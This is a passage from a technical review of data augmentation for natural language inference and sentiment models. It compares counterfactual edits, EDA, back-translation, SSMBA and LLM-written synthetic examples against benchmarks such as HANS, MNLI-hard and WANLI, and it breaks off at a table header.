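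Joshi and He found that contradiction was the most common label among the original pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation, and that including the edits made it even more common. The edits also increased the share of entailments among pairs where the premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words. Both shortcuts therefore became more reliable on the training set, although the method is meant to weaken them.

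The stronger link between negation and contradiction lowered accuracy on two tests. On the stress test that adds "and false is not true", models trained on edited data scored 49.6%, while models trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 57.5%. On real MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but doesn't contradict the premise, the scores were 55.7% with edited data and 63.3% with ordinary data. The effect of the stronger overlap pattern is harder to measure, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the non-entailed half of HANS.

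### Edits written by language models

A language model can write far more edits than crowdworkers can, and a program can tell it where to make them. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used this to attack the diversity problem directly. A parser splits a premise into phrases, and the program blanks out each phrase in turn and asks GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a chosen new label becomes correct. A filter discards edits that rely on common negation words or repeat too much of the hypothesis. A large NLI model then checks how far the edit from premise *P* to *P′* raises the probability of the new label *l′*:

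$$\Delta=p(l'\mid P',H)-p(l'\mid P,H)$$

Human raters agreed with the new label for 83% of a sample of these edits, the same share as for the crowdworkers' edits. GPT-3's edits also had much more varied wording, scoring 0.23 on Self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts in a set resemble each other, compared with 0.79 for the crowdworkers' edits. Chen, Gao and colleagues report that the resulting 75,000 examples raised smaller models' accuracy by six points on NLI robustness tests and by two points on data from other distributions.

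A later comparison in *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result for the same data. The paper also proposed a four-step method that changes both the training objective and the examples.

1. The program deletes all words of one part of speech from the data and measures how far a fine-tuned model's accuracy falls. For NLI, this identifies verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs as important.
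2. For each training example, it makes a positive copy by replacing a few words of the other parts of speech with an "unknown" token. The label stays the same.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a negative copy by changing a few of the important words so that the label flips.
4. The model learns to label the original and to place its vector nearer to the positive copy than to the negative one.

The last step adds a contrastive loss to the usual label loss:

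$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)+m\big)$$

Here *d* is the distance between two vectors and *m* is a required margin. If the positive copy is 0.4 away, the negative copy is 0.9 away and the margin is 1, the second term is 0.5. It reaches zero once the negative copy is at least 1.4 away. This loss teaches the model to ignore one kind of change and respond to another.

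The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The original training set had 1,666 SNLI pairs. MNLI-hard has two versions, one with familiar genres and one with new ones.

| Method | SNLI | Edited SNLI pairs | MNLI-hard, familiar genres | MNLI-hard, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.5 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Crowdworkers' edits | 88.3 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
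| DISCO edits | 79.8 | 78.7 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| SALAD | 88.4 | 80.9 | 74.1 | 74.9 |

Both sets of edits improved accuracy on edited pairs and lowered it on MNLI-hard. DISCO's edits, whose wording was much more varied, caused the larger drop. It is unclear why this contradicts the gains that Chen, Gao and colleagues report, but varied wording did not guarantee better generalisation. SALAD raised accuracy on each version of MNLI-hard, though by less than one point.

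The contrastive training appears to matter more than the edits. When Bae and colleagues simply added GPT's edits to the training data, accuracy averaged 68.8% across the two MNLI-hard sets, about five points below ordinary fine-tuning. When they used the same kind of edits in contrastive training, accuracy was 73.8% with positive copies from EDA and 74.5% with SALAD's own, the latter slightly above ordinary fine-tuning.

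On sentiment, the edits themselves did better, as in the earlier experiments. Across four outside datasets, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85.6%, crowdworkers' edits 88.9% and SALAD 92.2%. But EDA's random word changes, which keep the label, reached 90.4%, so some of the benefit of counterfactual edits may come from more varied text of any kind.

SALAD does not answer the diversity objection. It measures diversity by counting new words in the edited reviews (1,490, compared with 1,392 for crowdworkers), which doesn't show whether the edits change different kinds of evidence. For NLI, GPT-4o-mini wrote only edits between entailment and contradiction, leaving out neutral pairs. A model could therefore learn little from them about when a premise neither entails nor contradicts a hypothesis.

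Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, aimed the edits at shortcuts that a program had found. The program scores each two-word phrase *w* for its link to a label *l*:

$$\text{score}(w,l)=\log n(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}$$

where *n* is the number of times they occur together. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI hypotheses, always with contradiction, and scores 8.3. "In the" is far more frequent but hardly predicts the label, and scores about 2.2. GPT-5-mini then edits the premises of pairs with high-scoring phrases and leaves their hypotheses unchanged, so that each phrase occurs with conflicting labels. Two language models check the results, and the program keeps only edits that both accept.

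ELECTRA-small was fine-tuned on SNLI, then trained further on 14,631 original examples and their edited versions. The balanced setup also included an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, resampled before each pass. Consistency again requires the right label for both the original and its edited version.

| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
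| None | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Originals and edits only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| With ordinary pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Adding ordinary pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy on SNLI without reducing the gain in consistency. This fits Joshi and He's finding that edits did less harm when mixed into a larger set of ordinary data. The sampling is also easy to copy.

The experiment doesn't show that the model generalises better. The same pipeline produced the training and test edits, and Román Jaimes did not test on MNLI or HANS or measure how varied the edits were. The checking models also treated anything a premise omits as nonexistent. That may suit SNLI's photo captions, but it gives wrong labels for a government report or a telephone call.

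Model-written edits also often fail to change a classifier's answer. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models from 2024 and 2025 edit NLI pairs and tested the results on multilingual BERT. For English pairs, edits by Qwen2.5-7B changed the prediction in 45% of cases, compared with 43% for Gemma 3 27B and 51% for Llama 3.3 70B. For topic classification, the figures were 87% to 92%. An unchanged prediction can mean that the edit failed or that BERT overlooked it. Augmentation produced mixed gains, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that flawed edits limited them. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, have a language model revise its edits after feedback, including the classifier's confidence, and report substantial gains in performance and robustness.

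Better editing would fix wrong labels, but a correct edit can still leave most of the evidence unchanged. Larger edits may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a model rewrite reviews more freely and found that the rewrites beat crowdworkers' minimal edits in some sentiment tests. For NLI, a convincing experiment would group model-written edits by the kind of evidence they change and test whether training on some kinds helps with the others. Neither SALAD nor the balanced-sampling experiment does this.

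Another approach is to edit the shortcut and leave the evidence unchanged. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, do this at prediction time, without retraining the model. If the task is to predict a person's occupation from a biography, for example, a second model rewrites the biography for each gender, and the program averages the first model's predictions. On two text classification benchmarks, this often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on data without the shortcut. It works only for shortcuts the developer already knows about, so it lacks the main attraction of counterfactual augmentation.

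## Does it help to enlarge a dataset with rewritten copies?

Counterfactual edits require an editor who understands the task well enough to change the correct answer. A program can instead rewrite each training example several times, keep the old label and add the copies to the training set. This needs no annotators and suits almost any task, but it works only if the rewriting doesn't change the correct answer.

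### One sentence, three kinds of copy

EDA (Wei and Zou, 2019), the simplest of these methods, applies one of four random edits to each copy: synonym replacement, insertion, swapping or deletion. Synonyms come from a dictionary, and each inserted word is a synonym of a word already in the sentence. The first three edits make *n* = α*l* changes, where *l* is the sentence's length and α is typically 0.1. Deletion removes each word with probability α.

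Back-translation uses one model to translate a sentence into another language and a second to translate it back, which usually changes the wording. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) translated via German, generated six English versions of each sentence and kept the one whose words differed most from the original. Feng and colleagues point out that copies too similar to the originals can increase overfitting, while copies too different from them no longer represent the domain.

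Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, used a language model to do the rewriting. Their method damages a sentence *x* and then repairs it:

$$x'\sim q(x'\mid x),\qquad \hat x\sim r(\hat x\mid x')$$

The corruption step *q* selects a share of the words, masks 80% of these, replaces 10% with random words and leaves 10% unchanged. The reconstruction step *r* uses a pre-trained model such as RoBERTa to predict a word for each selected position, and samples from the predictions at random so that the copies differ. Ng and colleagues reason that natural sentences make up a tiny part of all possible strings of words, so random edits produce unnatural strings, which the language model turns back into natural sentences.

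The table shows all three methods applied to a sentence that praises a film. The EDA copies are Wei and Zou's own examples, while the last two rows illustrate what the other methods could produce.

| Method | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life. |
| EDA, synonyms | A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life. |
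| EDA, insertion | A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life. |
| EDA, swap | A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life. |
| EDA, deletion | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. |
| Back-translation | A sad, excellent human comedy set on life's back roads. |
| SSMBA | A sad, beautiful human comedy played out on the back streets of life. |

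All six copies are still positive, but mainly because each one keeps "superior" or replaces it with another word of praise. Deletion at a rate of 10% removes "superior" from one copy in ten, which leaves little sign that the writer liked the film. A translation model could translate the word in its other sense and produce "a sad, condescending human comedy". SSMBA could fill the gap with "dull", which fits the sentence as well as "beautiful", because the language model is not given the label.

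Swapping words leaves the label correct here, but in NLI it can change the correct label from entailment to neutral, as in the lawyer and actor example. EDA keeps the old label, so training on such a copy would teach the model the word-overlap shortcut.

Wei and Zou checked whether altered sentences kept their labels by plotting how a trained network represented them and the originals. The copies lay close to their originals, and Wei and Zou took this as a sign that most labels still held. This is weak evidence, since a network that misses an important change would also place the two sentences close together. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, argue that EDA's deletions lose information and can mislead a model. They insert only punctuation marks, which keeps every word in its original order, and report better results than EDA on all five of their datasets.

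### Small datasets and networks without pre-training

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five text classification tasks with an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), neither of which was a pre-trained language model. With 500 training examples, EDA raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9%. The gain was 0.8 points with 2,000 examples and stayed at about that level up to the full datasets. Models trained on half the data plus EDA copies reached 88.6%, compared with 88.3% for models trained on all the data without copies.

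Small datasets also benefited from more copies. Wei and Zou recommended sixteen copies of each example for a training set of 500 but four for 5,000 or more. Changing many words per sentence hurt performance, especially when the words were deleted. Wei and Zou did not expect EDA to help much with pre-trained models such as BERT, and cited an earlier study that found a negligible gain with ULMFiT, another such model.

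### No consistent gain with pre-trained models

Longpre and colleagues tested that expectation with EDA and back-translation on the base sizes of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. Their six datasets cover five tasks: sentiment (SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes), subjectivity, question type, sentence similarity, and NLI (MNLI). They trained on 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 examples, or on a full set of 3,900 to 8,700. They also improved EDA slightly by requiring each synonym to have the right part of speech, so that "back the government" could not become "rear the government".

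For every combination of model, dataset, size and method, the researchers tried 30 settings of learning rate, dropout and number of passes, with three random seeds each. They then used the best setting to train with 20 seeds and averaged the test accuracy of the ten runs that did best on validation data. The number of added copies ranged from half to twice the number of originals.

The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. For the three pre-trained models, it uses the better result of EDA and back-translation. The first two rows show Wei and Zou's results with EDA on five datasets, three of which Longpre and colleagues also used.

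| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
| CNN | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

BERT gained about a point from augmentation on small training sets and half as much on the full ones. XLNet and RoBERTa gained almost nothing with more than 500 examples, and RoBERTa did not gain with 500 either. These figures overstate the benefit because they use the better of two noisy results, which will often beat a single baseline by chance. In averages of the published accuracies, EDA and back-translation each lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by about half a point with 500 examples.

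In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, augmentation appears to have brought no significant gain in 43% of comparisons for BERT, 85% for XLNet and 87% for RoBERTa, though their description of the significance test is confusing. For RoBERTa, training without copies was significantly better in 28% of comparisons. Too little tuning is unlikely to explain the lack of gains, because doubling the number of settings for BERT on SST-2 changed augmentation's advantage by less than 0.2 points.

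The main exception was BERT on MNLI, where back-translation raised accuracy from 54.2% to 58.2% with 1,000 examples and from 62.5% to 66.5% with 2,000. Longpre and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: NLI is especially hard to learn from few examples, or the copies weakened shortcuts such as the link between the word "not" and contradiction. They did not test either explanation, and RoBERTa showed no such benefit. With EDA on 2,000 MNLI examples, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 72.6%, but the confidence interval is very wide, probably because some training runs failed.

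### Does pre-training make the copies redundant?

Longpre and colleagues propose that rewritten copies add little because pre-training on billions of words has already exposed the model to most ideas in many wordings. BERT had the least pre-training of the three models and gained the most, which fits this explanation.

They also looked at film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation, and that RoBERTa classified correctly without it. These reviews contained many unusual words and phrases, such as "wishy-washy". One hundred of them contained 206 words that appeared nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for 100 random reviews. This suggests that augmentation and pre-training help with the same kind of text.

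The evidence is indirect, however, because the three models differ in their training objectives as well as in the amount of pre-training, and nobody varied that amount alone. Shen and colleagues also improved RoBERTa-large's results on GLUE with back-translation, so extensive pre-training does not always remove the benefit.

Longpre and colleagues tested only on data from the same source as the training data. They name out-of-domain generalisation as one case where rewritten copies might still help, but only if the pre-training text contains little from the new domain.

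### SSMBA on unfamiliar domains

To test out-of-domain performance, Ng and colleagues trained a separate model on each domain of a dataset, then tested it on that domain and on the others. For MNLI, they trained models on five genres, with about 75,000 to 80,000 examples per genre, and tested each model on all ten genres. For Adversarial NLI, they treated the three rounds of data collection as domains. SSMBA added five rewritten copies of each example. The table shows the average accuracy of RoBERTa-base over five seeds, in per cent.

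| Added copies | MNLI, same genre | MNLI, other genres | Adversarial NLI, same round | Adversarial NLI, other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 80.6 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| EDA | 83.4 | 80.3 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| Back-translation | 84.2 | 81.0 | 45.9 | 42.9 |
| SSMBA | 85.7 | 82.4 | 48.5 | 43.8 |

SSMBA improved RoBERTa by 1.8 points on unfamiliar MNLI genres and 1.4 on the familiar one, so the gap between them hardly narrowed. On Adversarial NLI, it gained six points on the round used for training and nothing on the others. The copies made RoBERTa better at the task as the training data presented it, and part of that improvement carried over to similar text, but they did not specifically protect it against a change of domain.

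The sentiment experiments used LSTMs and CNNs without pre-training, on reviews from Amazon, Yelp and two film datasets. SSMBA raised average out-of-domain accuracy by 1.1 points for the LSTMs and 0.7 for the CNNs. EDA lowered it by 2.6 and 2.0 points, although Wei and Zou had found gains with the same kinds of network. Most of these training sets had 25,000 reviews, far more than the datasets where EDA had helped most. The Amazon and Yelp models also had to predict a rating from one to five stars instead of positive or negative, and changing a word can easily turn a four-star review into a three-star one.

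In a separate test with a CNN on reviews of baby products, SSMBA improved out-of-domain accuracy at almost every training-set size between 24 and 25,000 examples, so it seems not to need a large dataset. It also worked nearly as well when a smaller language model filled the gaps, with a gain of 0.73 points compared with 0.78 for RoBERTa-base.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies largely agree on the methods they both tested. In Ng and colleagues' experiments, EDA and back-translation also failed to improve RoBERTa's accuracy on familiar MNLI genres. On unfamiliar genres, accuracy changed little, falling 0.3 points with EDA and rising 0.4 with back-translation.

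SSMBA is the exception. It also helped in-distribution, so the choice of test cannot explain its gains. Those gains challenge the explanation given by Longpre and colleagues, who predicted that new methods would help only by supplying relevant language that the model had not seen in pre-training. On NLI, SSMBA used RoBERTa-base both to generate the copies and as the model fine-tuned on them, so the copies seem unlikely to have contained unfamiliar language.

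The gain more likely comes from the labels. SSMBA can keep the original label or take a new one from a teacher, a classifier trained on the original data. For MNLI, Ng and colleagues used soft labels, meaning the teacher's probabilities for all three answers. If a refilled word makes an entailment doubtful, the teacher might assign 0.6 to entailment and 0.4 to neutral, whereas EDA would keep the entailment label. Ng and colleagues describe this relabelling only for SSMBA, so differences in labels may partly explain how it compares with EDA and back-translation.

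The test on baby products supports the same conclusion. Soft labels gave the best results once the teacher was accurate enough. The copies also still helped when the program had corrupted 95% of the words. At that point they were text from a language model with labels from a teacher, which is closer to synthetic data than to paraphrase. On NLI, by contrast, heavy corruption made the model less accurate than one trained without copies. Soft labels cannot be the whole explanation, since SSMBA kept the original labels in the first round of Adversarial NLI and used the teacher's single most likely answer in the other two.

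### More examples or more training?

Adding copies also lengthens training. With 2,000 examples in batches of 50, one pass through the data updates the model 40 times. Adding 4,000 copies raises this to 120. A model trained on the enlarged dataset for the same number of passes therefore gets three times as many updates, which alone could explain any improvement. Longer training helped improve Aghajanyan and colleagues' ordinary RoBERTa baseline.

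Longpre and colleagues controlled for this by tuning the number of passes separately with and without copies, from 2 to 100 for BERT and from 2 to 20 for XLNet and RoBERTa. A model without copies could therefore make up the missing updates by repeating the originals, if that helped. With this control, most of the benefit disappeared for XLNet and RoBERTa.

Ng and colleagues trained every model until it converged, and training without copies took about a fifth as long as training with them. The baseline therefore probably didn't stop too early, but it still received fewer updates. They also found that accuracy rose with the number of copies per example, which could reflect more variety or longer training. Neither study reports a stricter test in which both models receive the same number of updates, with the baseline's extra updates using repeated originals.

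Extra updates certainly do not make up for poor copies, since RoBERTa lost in-distribution accuracy when Gokhale and colleagues doubled SNLI with EDA.

### The claim that word edits harm large language models

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* warns that EDA often makes large language models worse. It cites no source for this, though it introduces the discussion with *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which evaluated several robustness methods. That study tested EDA on T5, a 2019 Google model far smaller than current large language models. The survey counts T5 as a large language model, but most readers in 2026 would not.

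For each of three tasks, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on one dataset, with and without EDA, and tested it on that dataset and three others. The table gives the accuracy percentages from the first version of the paper.

| Task | Test set | Ordinary | With EDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (in-distribution) | 90.94 | 91.66 |
| Sentiment | DynaSent | 47.38 | 46.39 |
| Sentiment | SemEval | 49.90 | 48.02 |
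| Sentiment | SST | 75.16 | 75.82 |
| Toxicity | All four sets | 57.47 to 87.15 | identical on each |
| NLI | MNLI (in-distribution) | 89.40 | 65.57 |
| NLI | Adversarial NLI | 36.19 | 34.50 |
| NLI | ContractNLI | 37.06 | 46.25 |
| NLI | WANLI | 63.32 | 46.40 |

EDA raised accuracy on three of the twelve test sets and lowered it on five. The other four results, all in the toxicity row, match the baseline to two decimal places. Two separately trained models would almost never match that closely on four test sets, one of them with 97,320 examples, so the row probably repeats the baseline by mistake.

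The NLI results are also doubtful. The 24-point loss on MNLI is ten times what Gokhale and colleagues found on SNLI, and Ng and colleagues measured a loss of less than one point on MNLI. The apparent gain on ContractNLI may be another symptom of a failed run. Two other models in the same paper, T0-3B and T5-3B, scored exactly 46.29% on that set without fine-tuning, which suggests that 46.29% is the score for giving every pair the same label. The model size is also uncertain, because the text describes these models as T5-base but the baseline figures match those given elsewhere in the paper for T5-large. If the EDA model was T5-base and the baseline was T5-large, the comparison also favours the baseline.

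The remaining four results, all on sentiment, are two gains of about 0.7 points and two losses of one to two points. They fit the broader finding that EDA does little for pre-trained models, but they don't show that it usually harms them. The survey's explanation is that word edits disturb word frequencies and long-range connections, but Yuan and colleagues didn't measure these effects. They tested LLaMA-7B and two OpenAI models only by prompting them, so the study contains no evidence about fine-tuning such models on edited text.

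## Does it help to enlarge a dataset with new examples written by language models?

A rewritten example keeps the subject and most of the content of the original, so a rewritten photo caption is still a photo caption. A language model can also write new examples, with subjects and kinds of reasoning that the dataset lacks. These differ more from the existing data than the minimal edits that Román Jaimes had GPT-5-mini make, and they cost far less than examples from crowdworkers. But they need correct labels, and they may be too easy or contain the same shortcuts as the data that the language model learned from.

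### New examples modelled on hard ones

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built the WANLI dataset in four stages, using GPT-3 to write more examples of the kinds in MNLI that are difficult for a model.

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label after every pass through the data. They call an example ambiguous if this probability varies a lot. For each example in the most ambiguous quarter, a program found the four examples with the same label that RoBERTa represented most similarly.
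2. GPT-3 received these five examples as a prompt and wrote five new ones in the same vein.
3. A filter kept the half of the new examples that looked most ambiguous to RoBERTa.
4. Two crowdworkers labelled each remaining example and could revise or discard it.

The new examples have no labels when they reach the filter, so it uses the label whose probability varies the most:

$$\sigma(x)=\max_{y}\ \operatorname{std}_{e}\ p_e(y|x)$$

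Here *p_e* is the model's prediction after pass *e*. If the probability of entailment is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 after three passes, the standard deviation is 0.24. For a pair whose probability stays between 0.95 and 0.97, the standard deviation is about 0.01.

In one MNLI example, a 5% chance that a part has no defects entails a 95% chance that it has one. From this and four similar examples, GPT-3 produced a new example that applies the same reasoning to a different subject, with the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

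The final dataset has 107,885 examples. Workers revised only 3.5% of them, so they contributed mainly by labelling. The filter kept equal numbers of intended entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs, but workers labelled only 15% of the final examples as contradictions. Most of the pairs GPT-3 was meant to write as contradictions must have been something else or unusable, so the workers' labels were badly needed.

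The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy in per cent. The average covers eight outside test sets, including HANS and Adversarial NLI.

| Training data | Examples | HANS | Adversarial NLI | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 32.4 | 60.4 |
| MNLI plus WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 36.8 | 65.5 |
| MNLI with a quarter replaced by WANLI | 393,000 | 83.1 | 36.5 | 67.5 |
| WANLI only | 103,000 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 71.4 |

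Training on WANLI alone beat training on MNLI on all eight test sets, with about a quarter as many examples. All three mixtures contain the same WANLI examples, and the average score rises as the amount of MNLI falls. Liu and colleagues conclude that more data is not necessarily better when most of it is easy. Quantity does not explain the gain, since a model trained on 943,000 examples from MNLI, SNLI and Adversarial NLI combined scored only 78.7% on HANS.

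However, dropping MNLI lowers the score on MNLI itself. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found that T5-large scored 90.8% on MNLI after training on MNLI and 81.1% after training on WANLI.

It is also unclear which stage of the method matters most, because Liu and colleagues could not afford to build versions of the dataset without the filter or with randomly chosen prompts. WANLI does seem to contain weaker shortcuts than MNLI. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large sample of MNLI. Some single words still predict the label in WANLI, but apart from "not" and "no", they are mostly different from the predictive words in MNLI.

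### Synthetic examples from 38 domains

Hosseini and colleagues used no human labellers and aimed for varied subjects rather than difficult examples. One large Google model wrote premises in 38 domains, such as recipes, legal documents and support forums. Half the premises were short and half were a paragraph long. Another model, the 540-billion-parameter FLAN-PaLM, which the researchers had adapted to the task with MNLI, wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise. A 3-billion-parameter model did this badly, often copying part of the premise for an entailment or adding a negation for a contradiction.

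The result was 684,929 examples. Three of the researchers relabelled 500 of them. The synthetic label matched the majority answer 80% of the time, and 90% of the time when all three agreed.

Hosseini and colleagues tested T5 models on TRUE, a collection of eleven datasets in which a model judges whether a text is consistent with its source. The score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a consistent text above an inconsistent one, so random guessing would score 50.

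| Training data | T5-small (60 million parameters) | T5-large (770 million) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| MNLI, Adversarial NLI and WANLI | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Synthetic examples | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Training on the synthetic data beat training on the three existing datasets combined by 6.7 points for the smallest model, T5-small, and by less than 0.1 points for the largest, T5-XXL. We would expect this if training on synthetic data mainly transfers knowledge from FLAN-PaLM to the smaller model. FLAN-PaLM is 9,000 times the size of T5-small but only about 50 times the size of T5-XXL, which already had more of that knowledge from pre-training.

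Training on the synthetic data beat training on MNLI by 1.7, 5.5 and 2.4 points on Adversarial NLI for the three sizes, and came within about a point of it on MNLI itself. But reaching a decent score on most of the tests took around 300,000 synthetic examples, so variety did not make the data efficient.

### Why model-written examples tend to be easy

A language model given ordinary instructions, without hard examples to imitate, tends to write examples with obvious answers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. When they trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, it scored 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the three synthetic versions.

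The models had repeated the same few claims. GPT-4 often contradicted a photo caption by claiming that the people in it were swimming in a pool, a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in its 133,629 training pairs. Mistral often claimed that they were sitting on a bench. A simple classifier using only ten well-chosen words labeled over 60% of the synthetic hypotheses correctly, whereas on SNLI ten words barely beat always giving the most common label.

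Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, compared with 93% for SNLI, so wrong labels were not the problem with GPT-4's data. However, a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%), which suggests that GPT-4 reproduced the crowdworkers' shortcuts in a stronger form. Proebsting and Poliak did not train full NLI models on the data, so their results don't show how much harm these shortcuts do.

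Synthetic sentiment data has a similar weakness. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had several open models write sentences like those in a film-review dataset with five labels. By their measures, most of the synthetic sentences were easier to learn than the human ones. Classifiers trained on the synthetic sentences also performed worse. RoBERTa-large scored 58% on the original test set after training on human sentences, but 38% to 43% after training on the same number of synthetic ones. On Yelp reviews, it scored 57% with human sentences and 38% to 44% with synthetic ones.

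Asking for harder examples did not reliably help. One of Lago and colleagues' prompts asked for ambiguous sentences and included samples, but the resulting sentences were not consistently harder. Selecting the hardest third of the synthetic sentences afterwards generally gave worse results than selecting the third that RoBERTa most often classified correctly during training. A model trained on the hardest third of the human sentences also performed poorly, probably because mislabeled sentences count as hard under any measure based on the model's errors.

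### Does synthetic data strengthen the word-overlap shortcut?

A model that relies on word overlap might write examples that fit the overlap rule, and training on them would strengthen that reliance. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned one copy on MNLI and used it to write 1.8 million new examples. They fine-tuned other copies as classifiers, then trained these further on the synthetic examples. They expected accuracy to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS.

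The classifiers had six starting points, which differed in the number of MNLI examples they had already learned from: none, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or 391,722. The further training used 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples, with equal numbers for each label. For each size, Zhang and Pavlick compared three kinds of data:

- real MNLI examples;
- a random sample of the synthetic examples;
- a deliberately biased sample of the synthetic examples, in which every entailment had full word overlap and no other pair did.

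With the biased sample, accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS pairs that have full overlap but no entailment, which shows that the experiment could detect damage from synthetic data.

The random sample did not cause consistent damage. On MNLI, synthetic examples improved the classifiers that had seen little or no data, and with enough examples they worked about as well as real ones. Only the starting point of 20,000 showed the expected gain on MNLI together with a loss on HANS. With the largest starting point, HANS accuracy also dropped noticeably, but not steadily as training went on. Real MNLI examples usually improved HANS accuracy more than synthetic ones did, or hurt it less. HANS scores vary so much between training runs that one or two uneven curves are weak evidence either way.

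The counts of overlapping pairs help to explain why the damage was small. Full overlap occurred in 3.9% of the synthetic entailments, compared with 1.6% of MNLI's, but it was also about twice as common among the synthetic neutral pairs and contradictions, where it breaks the rule that overlap means entailment. The rule was right for about 90% of the fully overlapping pairs in MNLI and 92% of those in the synthetic data, so the generator had reproduced the shortcut at nearly its original strength. A random set of 73,080 synthetic examples would contain about 940 entailments that support the rule and 90 pairs that contradict it, compared with about 400 and 45 in the same number of MNLI examples.

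This result covers one shortcut and a generator that had learned to imitate MNLI closely. Examples that GPT-4 generated from written instructions strengthened a different shortcut, the link between single words in the hypothesis and the label. HANS does not measure that shortcut.

### What fine-tuning costs outside SNLI

A developer who fine-tunes a model through a company's paid service can choose the training examples but cannot change the loss or the training procedure. Adding many examples is also expensive. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, therefore fixed the budget at 10,000 SNLI examples and looked for better ways to use it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R and evaluated them on twelve test sets, averaging each result over five random seeds.

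One of the twelve sets is SNLI itself. Stacey and colleagues call six others challenging because the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on them. These six are the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, WANLI's test set, a set about causes and effects, and a set about conclusions that a text implies but doesn't state. The five easier sets are the two halves of MNLI, FEVER, the science-question set SciTail, and the more literal part of the set on implied conclusions.

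Fine-tuning on SNLI raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SNLI from 85.0% to 92.5%, but lowered its average accuracy from 64.8% to 59.6% on the hard sets and from 83.0% to 79.6% on the easier ones. Gemini's accuracy rose by ten points on SNLI and two on the easier sets, but fell by eleven on the hard sets. On implied conclusions, it fell from 85.1% to 58.8%.

These losses may not be due only to SNLI. The original models saw three worked examples and reasoned in writing before answering, while the fine-tuned models answered without written reasoning. Stacey and colleagues did not test the original models without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the training data and how much from answering directly.

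### Replacing 15% of the examples with synthetic ones

To test synthetic data, Stacey and colleagues replaced 500 random examples of each label with new ones, changing 15% of the 10,000 training examples in total. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each wrote their own examples, while Command R used those from GPT-4o-mini. The prompts asked for 51 kinds of text, such as song lyrics, a legal contract or orders on a submarine, and avoided the domains of the test sets.

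The simplest examples had a one-sentence premise and a one-sentence hypothesis. A longer version had a four-sentence premise. For a complex version, the prompt also specified how the hypothesis should relate to the premise, for example by contradicting one sentence while mentioning something related to another. The original model then labelled each pair eight times, and the program discarded any pair that did not get the same label every time.

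The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the hard and easier outside sets.

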